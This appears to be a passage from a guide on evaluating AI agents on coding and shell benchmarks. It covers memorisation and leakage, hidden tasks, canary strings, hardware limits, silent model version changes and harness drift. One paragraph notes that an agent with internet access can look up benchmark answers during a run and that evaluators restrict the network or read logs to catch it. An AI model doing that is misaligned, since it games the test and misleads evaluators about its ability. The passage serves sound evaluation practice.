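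If an agent succeeds by remembering a standard pipeline, its score is weak evidence of how it would do on tasks that have no published answer. Remembering pipelines is still useful, and experts do it too. An evaluator can test for reliance on memory by changing the task so that the familiar pipeline is wrong, for example by replacing human reads with bacterial ones, which need a different ploidy setting. The altered task may be harder for anyone, so an expert should attempt both versions. If the agent's success rate falls much more than the expert's, the agent was probably relying on memory.

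New tasks help because a model can't have memorized something that appeared after its training. Fu and colleagues used only code changes submitted after July 31, 2025. However, the projects are older, and instructions for building one may stay the same for years, so the models may have already seen how to build the environment even though the bug was new to them. Models trained in 2026 may have seen these code changes as well.

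Evaluators can keep tasks hidden instead. Koc and colleagues marked only 20 of ShellBench's 100 tasks for public release. If later models improve much more on those 20 than on the other 80, leakage is a likely reason. But outsiders can't look for faulty checkers in hidden tasks.

Terminal-Bench publishes its tasks but marks them with a canary string, a distinctive piece of text. Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding* page explains that the string is a request to developers to leave the data out of training. This works only if developers comply, and it doesn't stop an agent with internet access from looking up the answer during the run. The evaluator has to restrict the network to prevent such lookups or read the logs to detect them.

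### Machines and versions

An aligner that needs 30 GB of memory will crash on a 16 GB machine, and the crash will look like the agent's failure. Fu and colleagues ran everything on a machine with 32 processor cores and 128 GB of memory, and allowed 30 minutes to build each environment. They didn't vary these limits, but SWE-Builder's peak memory averaged 7.6 GB and RepoLaunch's 5.4 GB, so a 6 GB machine might have hurt only SWE-Builder.

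The model can change even when the evaluator changes nothing. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model with another version under the same name, without notice. Services that pass requests on to several providers may also supply compressed copies of a model, which can behave differently. Koc and colleagues left out one combination of model and harness because they couldn't control which provider would answer.

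A deliberate model upgrade can also lower the score, depending on the effort setting. GPT-6.2 Astra scored slightly higher on ShellBench than GPT-6 Astra at the highest effort setting (66.4% against 64.3%), but much lower at the lowest (50.5% against 60.1%).

Harnesses also change quickly. In Harness-Bench, the May 2026 version of OpenClaw had the lowest average cost of seven harnesses. In ShellBench, the October version was the most expensive of five harnesses running GPT-6 Astra, at $1.94 per run compared with $0.60 for Pi. The models and tasks also differed, so the new version may not be the cause, but OpenClaw's low cost in Harness-Bench did not carry over to ShellBench.

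The tasks can also change between runs. Build-Bench downloads a fresh copy of each project for every run, so changes by the project's maintainers can make a task easier or harder unless the evaluator fixes the version.

Evaluators should record the exact version of everything in the setup and test the agents they want to compare during the same period. When that isn't possible, they can rerun an old agent on a few of the old tasks each time they test a new one. If the old agent's success rate has changed by more than chance would explain, something in the setup has changed, and the new scores aren't comparable with the old ones.
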